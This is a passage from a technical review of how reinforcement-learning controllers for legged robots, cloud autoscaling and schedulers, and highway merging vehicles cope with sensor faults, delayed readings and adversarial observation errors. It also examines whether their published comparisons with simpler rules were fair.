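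The detector also raised false alarms. The real camera can't measure distances below about 10 cm, but the simulated one could, so images taken close to a stair edge looked abnormal. The robot then briefly walked by feel, which did no harm on stairs.

Switching discards an image even when only part of it is spoiled, so *CAP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, blends the two kinds of sensing instead. But mixing them too thoroughly can make a robot less stable. In *KiVi* (2025), a robot that processed vision and body readings separately walked cautiously but stably with its camera covered, while a version that mixed them sometimes pitched abruptly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) leaves tests of depth-sensor failure to future work.

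### Ground that a robot can't cross by feel

Wang and colleagues ran their corruption tests only on ordinary terrain, because no policy can recover the position of a gap from a useless image. Miki and colleagues had already noted that when the map lacks information about a cliff edge, their policy assumes that the ground continues, and the robot may step off. They suggest that a policy that explicitly estimates its uncertainty could first probe the ground with a foot.

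*STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid. In one test the depth image froze permanently, as with a stuck sensor, and in the other each image arrived 20 milliseconds late. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings.

| Terrain | Frozen image | Late image |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100 | 91.2 |
| Stairs down | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| High platform | 89.1 | 95.4 |
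| Gap | 0 | 96.8 |
| Stepping stones | 0 | 88.6 |

With a frozen image, the same policy climbed every staircase and failed at every gap. An average over the five terrains would be 55 per cent, which is not representative of any of them. On gaps and stepping stones, the robot has to fall back on stopping before the edge, which it can do only if it detects the fault in time.

Small delays can matter just as much. Lyu and colleagues trained their network to predict image features from body readings, body readings from images, and its own next state. When it was trained without these prediction tasks, its success rate on stepping stones fell to zero if images arrived 20 milliseconds late. A robot walking at one metre a second moves two centimetres in that time.

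On a real humanoid, the full system completed 98 of 100 trials. These included all 20 trials in which the robot climbed and descended stairs backwards, unable to see the upcoming steps. In the sequence the paper illustrates, a foot hit the first stair and then cleared the rest. Walking backwards is a milder test than covering the lens, because a working camera could still show the steps the robot had already passed.

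As a next step, Lyu and colleagues propose a longer memory of terrain the robot has already seen. *RoboDreamer* (2026) does something similar by randomly hiding a humanoid's observations during training, so that its policy has to continue from memory.

### When the body's own sensors fail

The ANYmal trials provide little evidence about faults in the joint encoders or the inertial sensor. Such a fault would remove the evidence the robot uses to detect a bad map. It could also corrupt the map, because the software needs the body's tilt to work out where the camera points. A three-degree tilt error shifts the apparent height of ground one metre ahead by about 5 cm.

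Research on faults in legged robots has mostly dealt with motors, especially joints that lock or lose power, according to *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026). In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead studied missing sensor data, removing individual joint, inertial and foot-contact readings at random during training. In simulation, losing half the readings lowered the average score only from 0.97 to 0.94, where 1 is the teacher's score, but random gaps are easy to fill from neighbouring readings. Dead joint encoders lowered performance more, although it dropped sharply only after several had failed.

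Liu and colleagues tested dead encoders only in simulation. Their real robot, a Unitree A1, walked with a reduced set of inputs, but they had retrained part of the policy for exactly that set. They point out that the robot would need a separate module to detect a faulty sensor and remove its readings. Without one, a stuck encoder would keep supplying a plausible angle.

In *Blind Dexterity* (Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues, 2026), a physical Unitree G1 humanoid walked and recovered from pushes without inertial readings. Its motors behave somewhat like springs, so the difference between the commanded and measured joint angles reveals the load on each joint, and the loads on the legs indicate how the body is leaning. In simulation, 96.1 per cent of robots survived the test with inertial readings and 90.4 per cent survived without them, so the failure rate more than doubled.

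Bhatt and colleagues trained that policy without the inertial sensor. A policy that has always relied on the sensor might respond very differently if the reading froze while the robot was upright, because the reading would still show an upright body as the robot tipped over. To test this, an engineer could freeze the reading mid-stride, with the robot on a safety line.

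## Cloud computing: late measurements, heavy workloads and the choice of comparison

Operators of online services measure load a few seconds late, and that load can multiply within a minute. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested how three well-known learned controllers for computer clusters cope with late readings, heavier workloads and corrupted inputs. The learned controllers usually outperformed simpler rules. But the most striking lead, by a controller that adds and removes computing capacity, arose because the rule it was compared with performed very badly when its readings were late. Against a realistic copy of the rule in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running such services, the lead shrank from 965 cost units to 23.

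### Adding and removing servers

An online service usually runs as several identical copies that share the incoming requests. Requests wait or fail if there are too few copies, and the owner pays for idle machines if there are too many. *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (Garí, Monge and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes horizontal scaling, which changes the number of machines, from vertical scaling, which changes the power of each one. Deciding which job runs on which machine is a separate task, called scheduling.

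The manual page Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes the standard rule for horizontal scaling. Every 15 seconds, the software calculates

desired copies = current copies × measured load / target load,

rounded up. The load is often the average processor use per copy. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies run at 90 per cent with a target of 75 per cent, so the rule asks for 60.

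By default, the rule does nothing if the measured load is within 10 per cent of the target. It adds copies immediately, but in any 15-second period it can at most double their number or add four, whichever is more. When it removes copies, it never goes below the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes, a period engineers call the stabilisation window.

The window matters most when readings are late. Suppose a service has a constant amount of work, enough to keep three servers fully busy. A simple rule adds a server when use is above 60 per cent and removes one when it is below 50 per cent, so it should settle at five or six. With up-to-date readings, a service that starts with four servers gains one and stays there. If the readings are three steps old, the rule keeps adding servers after it has enough, then keeps removing them after it has too few:

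4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, …

The number of servers keeps swinging even though the load is constant. With a five-minute window and 15-second steps, the rule still overshoots to eight servers, but then comes down one at a time and settles at six. It runs more servers than it needs for a few minutes.

Kubernetes also handles missing readings cautiously. If the remaining readings call for fewer copies, it counts the copies that are not reporting as exactly on target. If they call for more, it counts those copies as idle. Suppose five of ten copies stop reporting, the target is 50 per cent, and the other five run at 20 per cent. Based on those five alone, the service would be cut to four copies, but the rule cuts it only to seven.

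In a surge, the same caution can do harm. The rule counts silent copies as zero, so if five copies report 90 per cent and the other five report nothing, the average is 45 per cent. That is below the target, so the rule adds no copies, even if all ten are overloaded. Testing a surge and the loss of half the readings separately would not reveal this problem.

### Reacting to a flash crowd

Even with perfect readings, the rule acts only after load has risen, and new copies take time to start. *SPARK* (2026) reports a test in which traffic rose from zero to 500 requests a second within 30 seconds and stayed there for five minutes. A reactive rule that aimed for 50 requests a second per copy added capacity 42 seconds late, and 18.7 per cent of requests timed out. A version that forecast demand was 19 seconds late, and 12.6 per cent timed out.

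The forecasting version also ran 12.5 per cent more copies on average, so part of its advantage may come from the extra capacity. A reactive rule that aimed for about 44 requests per copy would have cost roughly as much and been a fairer comparison.

The same issue arises in *Learning to Remember* (2026), where a learned controller adjusts the target in the Kubernetes rule. The controller handled bursts well, mostly by keeping the target at 30 per cent, which leaves a lot of spare capacity. An operator could set that target by hand, so comparing the controller with the ordinary rule fixed at 30 per cent would show how much the learning adds.

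### Three systems and nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues chose three influential systems with different tasks.

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presents DeepRM, which decides which waiting jobs to start on a cluster with limited processors and memory. Its performance measure is *slowdown*, the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by the time needed to run it. DeepRM learned to hold back long jobs, even when there was room for them, so that short jobs arriving soon afterwards could start immediately.

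*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, which schedules jobs made of many dependent stages to minimise their average completion time. The third system, from *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019), is an autoscaler that changes both the number and the size of an application's containers. It stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network and keeps learning while it runs.

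Khilji and colleagues applied three disturbances to each system:

- **Late readings.** The controllers acted on old information. For the autoscaler, the delay was 10 seconds, a value based on measurements from Google's clusters.
- **Heavier-tailed workloads.** A few jobs became far larger than the rest.
- **Adversarial inputs.** The researchers shifted the learned policy's inputs slightly, in directions likely to change its decisions.

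The first two disturbances affected the learned controller and its comparator alike. The third affected only the learned controller.

For each of the nine combinations, the researchers predicted that the learned controller's performance would degrade more than that of a simple rule taken from the system's released code. They recorded the comparator, the size of the disturbance, the measure and the statistical test in a timestamped document before running any test with a disturbance. Such *pre-registration* prevents researchers from trying several delays and reporting only the one that suits their argument. The proposed benchmark *BatchBench* (2026) also states its predictions in advance, including one that learned autoscalers will do worse on workloads they were not trained on.

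Each test used 30 pairs of runs. Both controllers in a pair faced the same jobs, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other:

Δ = comparator's score − learned controller's score

Lower scores are better on all three measures, so a positive Δ means that the learned controller did better. Pairing the scores removes much of the effect of luck, because an unusually hard set of jobs raises both. The researchers also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, because nine independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would give at least one false alarm 37 per cent of the time even if none of the disturbances had any effect. Under this correction, the smallest p-value must be no greater than 0.05/9, the next smallest no greater than 0.05/8, and so on.

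### Seven defeats that did not happen

The table shows the average Δ. The units differ between rows, so only the signs and the changes within a row are comparable.

| System | No disturbance | Late readings | Heavier tail | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM (slowdown) | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima (completion time) | ahead by 3.0% | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi autoscaler (cost) | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |

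The researchers had predicted nine negative numbers under disturbance but found two. Both were for the autoscaler, which already performed worse than the simple rule without any disturbance.

The scoring limits how much the other seven results show about robustness. The prediction was that learned controllers would degrade more, but Δ measures which controller is ahead, and one with a large lead can degrade more than its rival and stay ahead. DeepRM's lead fell from 24.5 to 23.6 under adversarial inputs while its comparator read the true state, so the learned policy did degrade slightly more. The change is too small to distinguish from chance, but even a larger one would have counted as a failed prediction as long as DeepRM stayed ahead.

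### The autoscaler and its weak rival

The autoscaler's lead of 965 units is large compared with its cost of about 204 when Khilji and colleagues reproduced its published results without disturbances. The simple rule in the released simulator had no stabilisation window. With readings 10 seconds old, it swung between the smallest and largest permitted number of copies, as in the example above, and load repeatedly rose to about three times what the running copies could handle.

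Khilji and colleagues then repeated the tests with a controller they wrote to follow the Kubernetes specification, using the 10 per cent tolerance, the five-minute window and a target of 50 per cent.

| Condition | Δ against the simulator's rule | Δ against the Kubernetes-like rule |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
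| Adversarial inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Under delay, the learned autoscaler's lead is about 42 times smaller against the realistic rule. It loses in the other three conditions.

In those three conditions, the simulator's rule had a cost about 54 units lower than the Kubernetes-like rule, presumably because it did not keep spare copies running for five minutes. It performed very badly only when its readings were late. Like the greedy traffic rule under doubled demand, it did well on ordinary days but was still a poor comparator. A fair comparator is a controller that someone would run under the disturbance being tested.

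Some evidence still favours the learned autoscaler. It went from 31.6 units behind the Kubernetes-like rule to 23.0 ahead when readings became late, so the delay worsened the rule's result by about 55 units more than the autoscaler's. But this depends on the rule's settings. Khilji and colleagues tried eight combinations of target and window, and the learned autoscaler won under delay in only three, all with a target of 50 per cent or lower, and by at most 62 units. An operator who chose a higher target would have done better with the simple rule in every condition.

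Without disturbances, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 configuration changes per test window, compared with 56 for the simulator's rule. Operators would notice this difference, but the cost formula hides it by giving changes a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.90 for broken service promises and 0.09 for the cost of resources. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 made the simple rule's lead almost five times as large. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting service failures, changes, overload and delays separately, so that each operator can apply its own weights.

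### DeepRM and Decima

Most of DeepRM's apparent tolerance to delay came from how the fault was simulated. A scheduler working from out-of-date information about the queue can choose an action that is no longer possible, and the test software then did nothing for that step. This happened to Tetris*, the rule DeepRM was compared with, in 68.6 per cent of the disturbed steps. When the researchers instead let Tetris* start the first job that fitted, DeepRM's lead fell by 63 per cent, to about 72.

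The original claim for Decima is difficult to reproduce. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues reported that it cut average completion time by 21 per cent in 100 experiments, each with 20 jobs, on a real cluster of 25 worker machines. They compared it with a strong baseline that divided the cluster among jobs according to their size, and they re-tuned that baseline for every experiment.

Khilji and colleagues could not reproduce that test because Decima's released code includes a simulator but not the real cluster or the strongest comparators from the paper. Instead, they trained Decima with the released code and compared it with the best simple rule in that code, which they describe as a fixed division of the servers. Decima performed 3.0 per cent better than this rule.

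The re-test shows that an outsider cannot confirm the 21 per cent gain from the released material. It doesn't show that the true gain is 3 per cent, because the comparator, the machines and probably the quality of the trained policy all differ. The original researchers trained every policy for at least 50,000 iterations, while Khilji and colleagues trained theirs for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch in the released code is one iteration, their policy had at most a fifth of the training.

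Khilji and colleagues also tried a second comparator, which always works on the job with the least remaining work. They call it stronger, but Decima beat it in all four conditions, and by larger margins than it beat the fixed division. With heavier-tailed work, the margin was about 410,000 units instead of 8,044. If the units and jobs are the same in both comparisons, the second comparator was the weaker one, so beating it adds little to the evidence for Decima. Its weakness would fit the original Decima experiments, in which a similar rule wasted servers by assigning all of them to the smallest job.

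### When the verdict changes sign

The researchers had committed in advance to repeating each test with smaller and larger disturbances. The winner stayed the same in all but one of the nine combinations. Decima won comfortably at the main delay setting, 1.0 on the simulator's scale, but at 0.25 the fixed division won by 13,305 units and came out ahead in 24 of 30 pairs. Testing only one of these settings could have produced strong statistical support for either method, depending on the setting chosen. The reversal is odd because a shorter delay should be easier to handle. Khilji and colleagues found no error in how they generated the delays. Since each setting used new random delays, they draw no conclusion about settings between those tested.

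The simulator's rule, the first baseline, was competitive with the learned autoscaler when readings were up to two seconds old, but fell far behind when they were five seconds old or more. The Kubernetes-like rule stayed within about 101 units of the learned autoscaler at every delay tested.

Switching off learning also changed which controller did better under the 10-second delay. The autoscaler beat the simulator's rule by 965 units with learning on, but lost by 234 as a frozen policy. Continued learning may have let it adjust to the late readings, but this comparison can't isolate that effect because the frozen version was already poor without any delay, with a cost of 609 instead of 204. An operator who does not allow learning on a live service therefore can't rely on results from the version that learns.

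### Harmless wrong decisions

The adversarial inputs changed many decisions but had little effect on outcomes. They altered DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8 per cent of the states in one check, and the autoscaler's action in 20.9 per cent of steps. The autoscaler's cost rose by only about 5 units, and DeepRM's slowdown barely changed. In the building simulation by Saad Saoud, wrong ventilation decisions also had little effect on comfort.

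One possible explanation is that several actions are nearly equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this by letting DeepRM see only three waiting jobs instead of ten. With fewer alternatives, a wrong choice should have done more harm, but they detected no increase. The cause remains unknown, so it is unclear whether another cluster would have the same protection.

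### Heavier jobs

Computer jobs often vary enormously in size. To imitate this, Khilji and colleagues replaced the usual exponential distribution of job times with a Pareto distribution, for which the chance that a job takes longer than x is

P(T > x) = (m/x)^1.5, for x above the minimum m.

The mean is 3m, so about one job in 160 is at least ten times as long as the mean. With an exponential distribution of the same mean, about one job in 22,000 is that long. For Decima, the researchers instead gave more weight to large jobs, based on records from Alibaba's clusters.

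The results are mixed. DeepRM's lead grew from 24.5 to 91.8. DeepRM keeps room for short jobs, which may be especially useful when a single long job can block the cluster, although the study did not test this explanation.

Decima's result is close to a draw, with wins in only 16 of 30 pairs. Tossing a fair coin 30 times would give at least 16 heads 43 per cent of the time. Decima's average lead of 8,044 units came from a few pairs with large differences. The result passed the corrected test with a one-sided p-value of 0.033, but would have failed the two-sided version, at 0.066.

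The autoscaler did worse, and the choice of comparator hardly matters. Compared with the undisturbed test, its performance worsened by 20.2 units more than that of the simulator's rule and 20.8 units more than that of the Kubernetes-like rule. This is the study's clearest sign of a realistic change in workload harming a learned controller more than conventional ones. The loss is modest, about a tenth of the autoscaler's ordinary cost.

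### Sudden surges remain mostly untested

Khilji and colleagues cite events such as a software release or a marketing campaign as the reason for their workload test, but they changed the size of the jobs. A marketing campaign brings many more requests within minutes, most of them ordinary, whereas a heavy-tailed distribution of job sizes produces an occasional giant job at any time of day. Both create queues, but a controller can't prepare for them in the same way. The study has no test in which arrivals suddenly multiply and then return to normal.

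The delay results are somewhat relevant to surges, because a late reading matters only when load changes. During the ramp in the *SPARK* test, traffic grew by about 17 requests per second each second. A reading 10 seconds old was therefore about 167 requests per second too low, a load that takes more than three copies to handle.

The original papers add some evidence about sustained heavy load. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues tested DeepRM with arrivals of up to 190 per cent of the cluster's capacity. At 130 per cent, its average slowdown was 2.81, compared with 4.59 for Tetris*, but its average completion time was longer, at 17.55 steps compared with 16.25. DeepRM had been trained to reduce slowdown, and it did so by holding back long jobs, which increased the average completion time.

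Decima's developers tested a change in load directly. In the test, a new job arrived every 45 seconds on average, which kept the cluster about 85 per cent busy.

| Controller | Average completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best tuned rule | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained at the test load | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained with a job every 75 seconds | 104.8 |
| Decima, trained on a range of loads | 82.3 |
| Same, with the arrival rate as an extra input | 76.6 |

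The policy trained with a job arriving every 75 seconds, a load of about 51 per cent, performed worse than the tuned rule when arrivals rose by two thirds. Training on a range of loads made the policy better than the rule again, and adding the current arrival rate to its inputs widened the gap. This supports the idea from the traffic studies that varied training helps more when the inputs include information about the current condition. But the training range included the test load, and the load did not jump during the test. In a real surge, a policy that gets the arrival rate from a running average would also receive this information late.

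Decima still beat the best rule when it was trained without estimates of job length. As with the humanoid trained without its inertial sensor, this result gives little evidence of how a policy would perform if it lost the input during use.

The simulators in the 2026 re-test leave out competition between programs for shared hardware, very short bursts and irregular scheduling delays. Khilji and colleagues argue that these omissions matter less when comparing two controllers on the same jobs. That holds only if the missing effects would affect both controllers about equally, and they might affect an autoscaler that makes 27 times as many changes more. The re-test also covers only three systems, two of them from overlapping teams.

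### A learned system in daily use at Alibaba

Khilji and colleagues write that after more than a decade of research, reinforcement learning is not in large-scale production use for managing cloud services. They blame incentives to publish gains over convenient comparators. Their experiments support the point about comparators but don't measure incentives. Companies may also prefer simple rules because they are cheap to run and easy to understand.

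Work in a neighbouring field, stock ordering, has gone further. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that orders stock for Tmall, an online shop run by the Chinese company Alibaba. By October 2025 the policy controlled all the stock that Alibaba itself manages there, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Ordering stock resembles autoscaling because both mean paying for capacity before knowing the demand, but it is easier to simulate. Replaying old sales against a new ordering policy gives a fair picture of what would have happened, whereas the effect of a change in a busy cluster depends on everything else that is running.

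The policy has a conventional rule built into it:

order = max(target stock − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

The neural network sets only the target, by choosing weights for recent sales, forecasts and a constant. Like the Kubernetes rule, this formula automatically orders less when there is already plenty of stock. In tests on past data, it greatly improved the learning method that Alibaba later used.

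Alibaba compared the policy with the algorithms it was already using, some of which were earlier learned ones, and this is the kind of comparison Khilji and colleagues ask for. A pilot in July 2024 cut the average time goods stayed in stock by 9.53 days and the share of days ending out of stock by 0.83 per cent. But the company had picked problematic products for the pilot, and such products may improve anyway. A broader comparison in April 2025 used simulations of the old algorithms under the same conditions. The new policy reduced storage time by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts.

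None of this evidence comes from a sales peak. Xie and colleagues also found that storage time was 20 per cent lower in July and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but they chose those months because there were no major promotions. They report no results for Singles' Day on 11 November, Alibaba's best-known sale.

Tests with sudden demand surges would be useful. Orders typically take five or seven days to arrive, so an unexpected surge can be over before new stock comes in. Until then the shop depends on its reserves, which the new policy keeps smaller. Stock for two days of ordinary sales lasts only 16 hours if sales triple. The policy receives information about upcoming promotions, which should help with planned events. But Alibaba aims to retrain it every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so a policy trained just before Singles' Day has no training data from the previous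 one.

A peak that sells out a product also hides the true demand, because recorded sales cannot exceed the stock, just as a saturated sensor cannot read above its maximum. Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time the product ran out. If 100 units sell out halfway through the day, a steady rate implies a demand of 200 for the day. If they sell out in the first hour of a promotion, the same assumption implies 2,400, which is too high if the rush fades later in the day.

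The stockout measure would also leave out much of the damage, because it counts days rather than lost sales. A quiet Tuesday with one missed sale counts the same as a Singles' Day with ten thousand. Alibaba could repeat its April 2025 comparison for a November sales event, running the old algorithms on the same demand and estimating how many sales each policy would have lost.

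## Vehicles merging on a highway: faults chosen by an adversary

The cloud study used adversarial inputs to test controllers that had finished training. An adversary can also take part in the training, so that a policy trains on the sensor errors that harm it most. Yuchen Shi, Huaxin Pei and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, using simulated connected vehicles, which exchange data by radio. Their best policy had collisions in 2.4 per cent of runs without faults, 6.8 per cent against the adversary it had trained with, and 10.4 per cent under random errors. The last figure is surprising because random errors should be the easier test.

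### What each vehicle observes

Four vehicles approach the point where a one-lane ramp joins a one-lane main road. Each vehicle controls only its own acceleration. It observes itself and up to four neighbours, which are the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane. For each of these it receives four numbers: whether the vehicle exists, its position along the road, its speed and its lane.

In the study, only a neighbouring car's position and speed can be wrong. The researchers considered the other two numbers difficult to corrupt, so the study does not cover a sensor that misses a car altogether.

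A false reading in one vehicle can affect all the others. In one run, vehicle 4's sensors showed vehicle 2 as closer and slower than it was. Vehicle 4 braked, then vehicles 1 and 3 braked too, and vehicle 3 passed the merging point far behind vehicle 2. Checking their own sensors would not have helped vehicles 1 and 3, because vehicle 4 really was braking. In the notation of the first section, the fault changes O for vehicle 4 but P for the others, whose surroundings no longer behave as they did in training.

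### An agent that chooses the error

Chance decides which vehicle misperceives which neighbour. A neural network, the fault-injecting agent, then chooses the size of the error. It receives the true observations of all four vehicles and the identity of the affected pair, and it outputs an error b with one part for position and one for speed:

false reading = true reading + b, with each part of b between −ε and ε.

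The agent's reward is the negative of the vehicles' total reward. The vehicles lose one point per time step and a larger amount for a collision, and they gain points for finishing early and keeping a suitable speed. The agent and the driving policy learn at the same time, so once the vehicles can handle one error, the agent searches for another.

Shi and colleagues argue that most random errors have little effect on a policy, so training on them can miss the critical ones. Engineers can't easily pick the critical errors by hand, because it is hard to predict what will mislead a neural network.

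### Detecting and correcting the error

Each vehicle also has a fault detector, a recurrent network that draws on earlier readings. For every neighbour, it estimates the probability that the current reading is false and what the true values are. The policy receives the raw reading, the probability and the estimate, so it can use both the reading and the estimate, whereas the selector in the air-conditioning system passed on only one value.

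The detector learns from readings labeled true or false, which the simulator can provide. All vehicles share one driving policy, trained with MADDPG. During training, each vehicle also has a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the return from all vehicles' true observations and actions. The vehicles don't need the critics after training.

In 1,000 test runs, the detector caught 95.8 per cent of 9,708 false readings and raised 37 false alarms on 59,748 correct ones. But 14 per cent of the readings in this test were false. If only 0.1 per cent were false, about four in ten alarms would be false at the same error rates. The estimates cut the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres, which is still most of a car's length.

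The detector can also catch a fast drift. When a position error grew by one metre per step, the detector recognised the error at four metres, because the neighbour appeared to keep accelerating. A slower drift would probably go undetected for longer, as with the thermometer.

### Collisions and delays

The next table shows the percentage of runs with a collision for the best of six policies trained with each method. All three methods used a fault-injecting agent during training.

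| Faults in the test | Full method | Without the detector | Plain MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Random errors | 10.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| From the agent it trained with | 6.8 | 13.2 | 17.6 |
| From an agent retrained against the finished policy | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.6 |

The full method had the fewest collisions in every row. These rates are a poor guide to real roads, because the researchers deliberately made the task hard, with tight spacing and widely varying initial speeds. The differences in efficiency, measured in time steps to completion, were small. The full method took 17.7 steps without faults and 18.0 against the retrained agent, compared with 17.5 and 18.4 for plain MADDPG.

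Shi and colleagues describe their method as nearly matching a system without faults. Averaged over the six training runs, the full method had collisions in 12.5 per cent of runs under adversarial faults, compared with 11.3 per cent for plain MADDPG trained and tested without faults. That comparison is generous, because the full method has fewer collisions than plain MADDPG when neither faces faults. Adversarial faults almost tripled the full method's collision rate from its fault-free level in the table, and random faults more than quadrupled it.

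The comparators are also all versions of one learning method. A rule-based merging controller would have been a useful comparison, especially since Pei had already published fault-tolerant rules for vehicles at intersections. Removing the detector also removes the vehicle's memory, so the second column can't show which of the two matters more.

The random errors obeyed the same limits as the adversary's, and the affected pair was chosen at random in both tests. A true worst case would therefore do at least as much harm as random errors. The adversary from training did less harm than random errors, so it had not found the worst case. If each rate comes from 1,000 runs, the gap between 6.8 and 10.4 per cent is nearly three standard errors. Random errors probably did more harm because the detector was trained on large errors, while random ones are often smaller and harder to detect.

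The retrained agent lowered the vehicles' reward further than random errors did, but it caused no more collisions. Policies trained on random errors showed a similar pattern. When a new agent attacked the full method trained this way, average reward fell from −0.14 to −5.72, but collisions rose only from 12.9 to 13.3 per cent. The runs took 1.3 steps longer, so the agent had mostly learned to delay the vehicles.

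In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned that an adversary that minimises the driving reward may never focus on causing crashes, because that reward also includes efficiency and comfort. They reward their adversary only for collisions. A safety test needs this kind of adversary, because a delay is much easier to cause than a crash.

### The worst permitted error

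The general theory comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their *state-adversarial decision process*, the world is in state s, but the policy receives a reading ŝ that an adversary picks from a permitted set B(s). The set usually contains every reading within ε of the truth. The value of a fixed policy π under the worst permitted errors is

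V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

The policy chooses its action a from the false reading, but the next state s′ and the reward R depend on the true state. Because the minimum takes later steps into account, the adversary may choose an error that is harmless now but sets up a crash later.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst errors is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward reversed, so a fault-injecting agent can learn by trial and error. The on-ramp agent is weaker than the adversary in this theory because it can't choose the affected pair.

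Suppose a car can either merge or yield, and merging is safe only if the gap is at least 25 metres. The policy merges when the sensor reads 25 metres or more. The true gap is 20 metres, and an adversary can change the reading by up to 6 metres. If the adversary adds 6 metres, the sensor reads 26 and the car merges into a gap that is too short. A random error, equally likely to take any value from −6 to +6 metres, causes the unsafe merge only if it is at least +5, which happens one time in 12.

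Zhang and colleagues give an example that also shows a possible drawback of protection. A program moves among three states and has two actions, stay and move on. It earns one point per step for moving on from the first state or for staying in either of the others. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a perfect score is 100. The adversary may replace any state's reading with that of any other state.

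| Policy | Correct readings | Random readings | Worst readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct readings | 100 | about 56 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The outer columns come from the 2020 paper, and the middle one follows from the same rules if each reading is equally likely to show any of the three states. False readings don't affect the coin because it doesn't use the readings. It does much better than the ordinary policy in the worst case, but worse in the other two columns. Replacing the ordinary policy with the coin therefore makes sense for an engineer who expects an attacker, but not for one who expects random faults.

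The example also helps prove that there may be no single memoryless policy that is best in every state under the worst errors. A policy that protects one state can lose value in another.

### Broken sensors do not aim

The case for adversarial training is strongest when many readings can be wrong at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker with 111 inputs. An ordinary policy scored 5,687 with correct readings and 5,261 with random errors. With errors of the same maximum size chosen by a trained adversary, it scored −872 because it walked backwards. Random testing would have made this policy look robust. If the worst error needs a particular sign on each input, a random error gets all 111 signs right about once in 10³³ tries.

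An error in the on-ramp test has only two parts, position and speed, so a random error has the most harmful combination of positive and negative signs about one time in four. This may be why random errors caused as many collisions in that test as the adversary's did. An ordinary fault usually affects one sensor and a few numbers, so it resembles the on-ramp test more than the Ant test. A common-cause failure can corrupt many readings together, but even then the errors are not chosen to do the most damage.

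The two kinds of error also differ in size. Random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε are on average half the maximum size. The on-ramp adversary's position errors had a mean size of 9.1 metres and a root mean square of 9.3, so most were about equally large, probably close to the limit. Some of the difference between adversarial and random faults may therefore come from the size of the errors rather than from how the adversary chose them. Testing with random errors of the full permitted size would separate the two effects.

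Training for the worst case can also make a policy too cautious. In the merging example, a car that waits for a reading of 31 metres is safe against every permitted error, but when its sensor is working, it rejects all the safe gaps between 25 and 31 metres. *From Attacks to Curricula*, the 2026 driving study, reports that unrestricted adversarial training can make a policy collapse into overly conservative driving.

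One common remedy for false readings has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues penalise a policy during training if a permitted error would change its action much. But a policy that barely reacts to a false change of that size also barely reacts to a real one. The 2021 study reports that, on a simulated running robot, this penalty cut the score with correct readings from 7,117 to 3,632. Adding memory and a trained adversary raised that score to 6,157. The lowest score under attack was then 4,806, compared with −660 for the ordinary policy.

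The loss is not inevitable. In the 2020 study, the penalty improved a simulated humanoid's score even when the readings were correct. On the on-ramp, the full method took only about 1 per cent longer than plain MADDPG when there were no faults.

Another way to limit caution is to make attacks rare. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave its adversary a fixed number of attacks per run and rewarded it only for safety failures such as collisions. The driving policy trained on a mixture of experience with and without attacks. Under continuous attack in testing, the policy succeeded about as often as the best earlier method and had 27 per cent fewer collisions.

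Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, instead trained several policies and chose among them based on recent rewards. Finding the best policy took up to 800 episodes, which is far too slow for a fault that appears during a single merge.

An adversary is most useful for finding weaknesses, but estimating how often a fault will cause a crash requires errors that match how real sensors fail. Searching for the most likely failure, a method used to test aircraft collision avoidance systems, serves both aims.

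### The size of the permitted set

In the merging example, the result depends entirely on ε. The table keeps the true gap at 20 metres.

| Largest permitted error | Worst case | Chance that a random error causes an unsafe merge | Reading needed for guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | Car yields | 0% | 29 metres |
| 6 metres | Unsafe merge | 8% | 31 metres |
| 10 metres | Unsafe merge | 25% | 35 metres |

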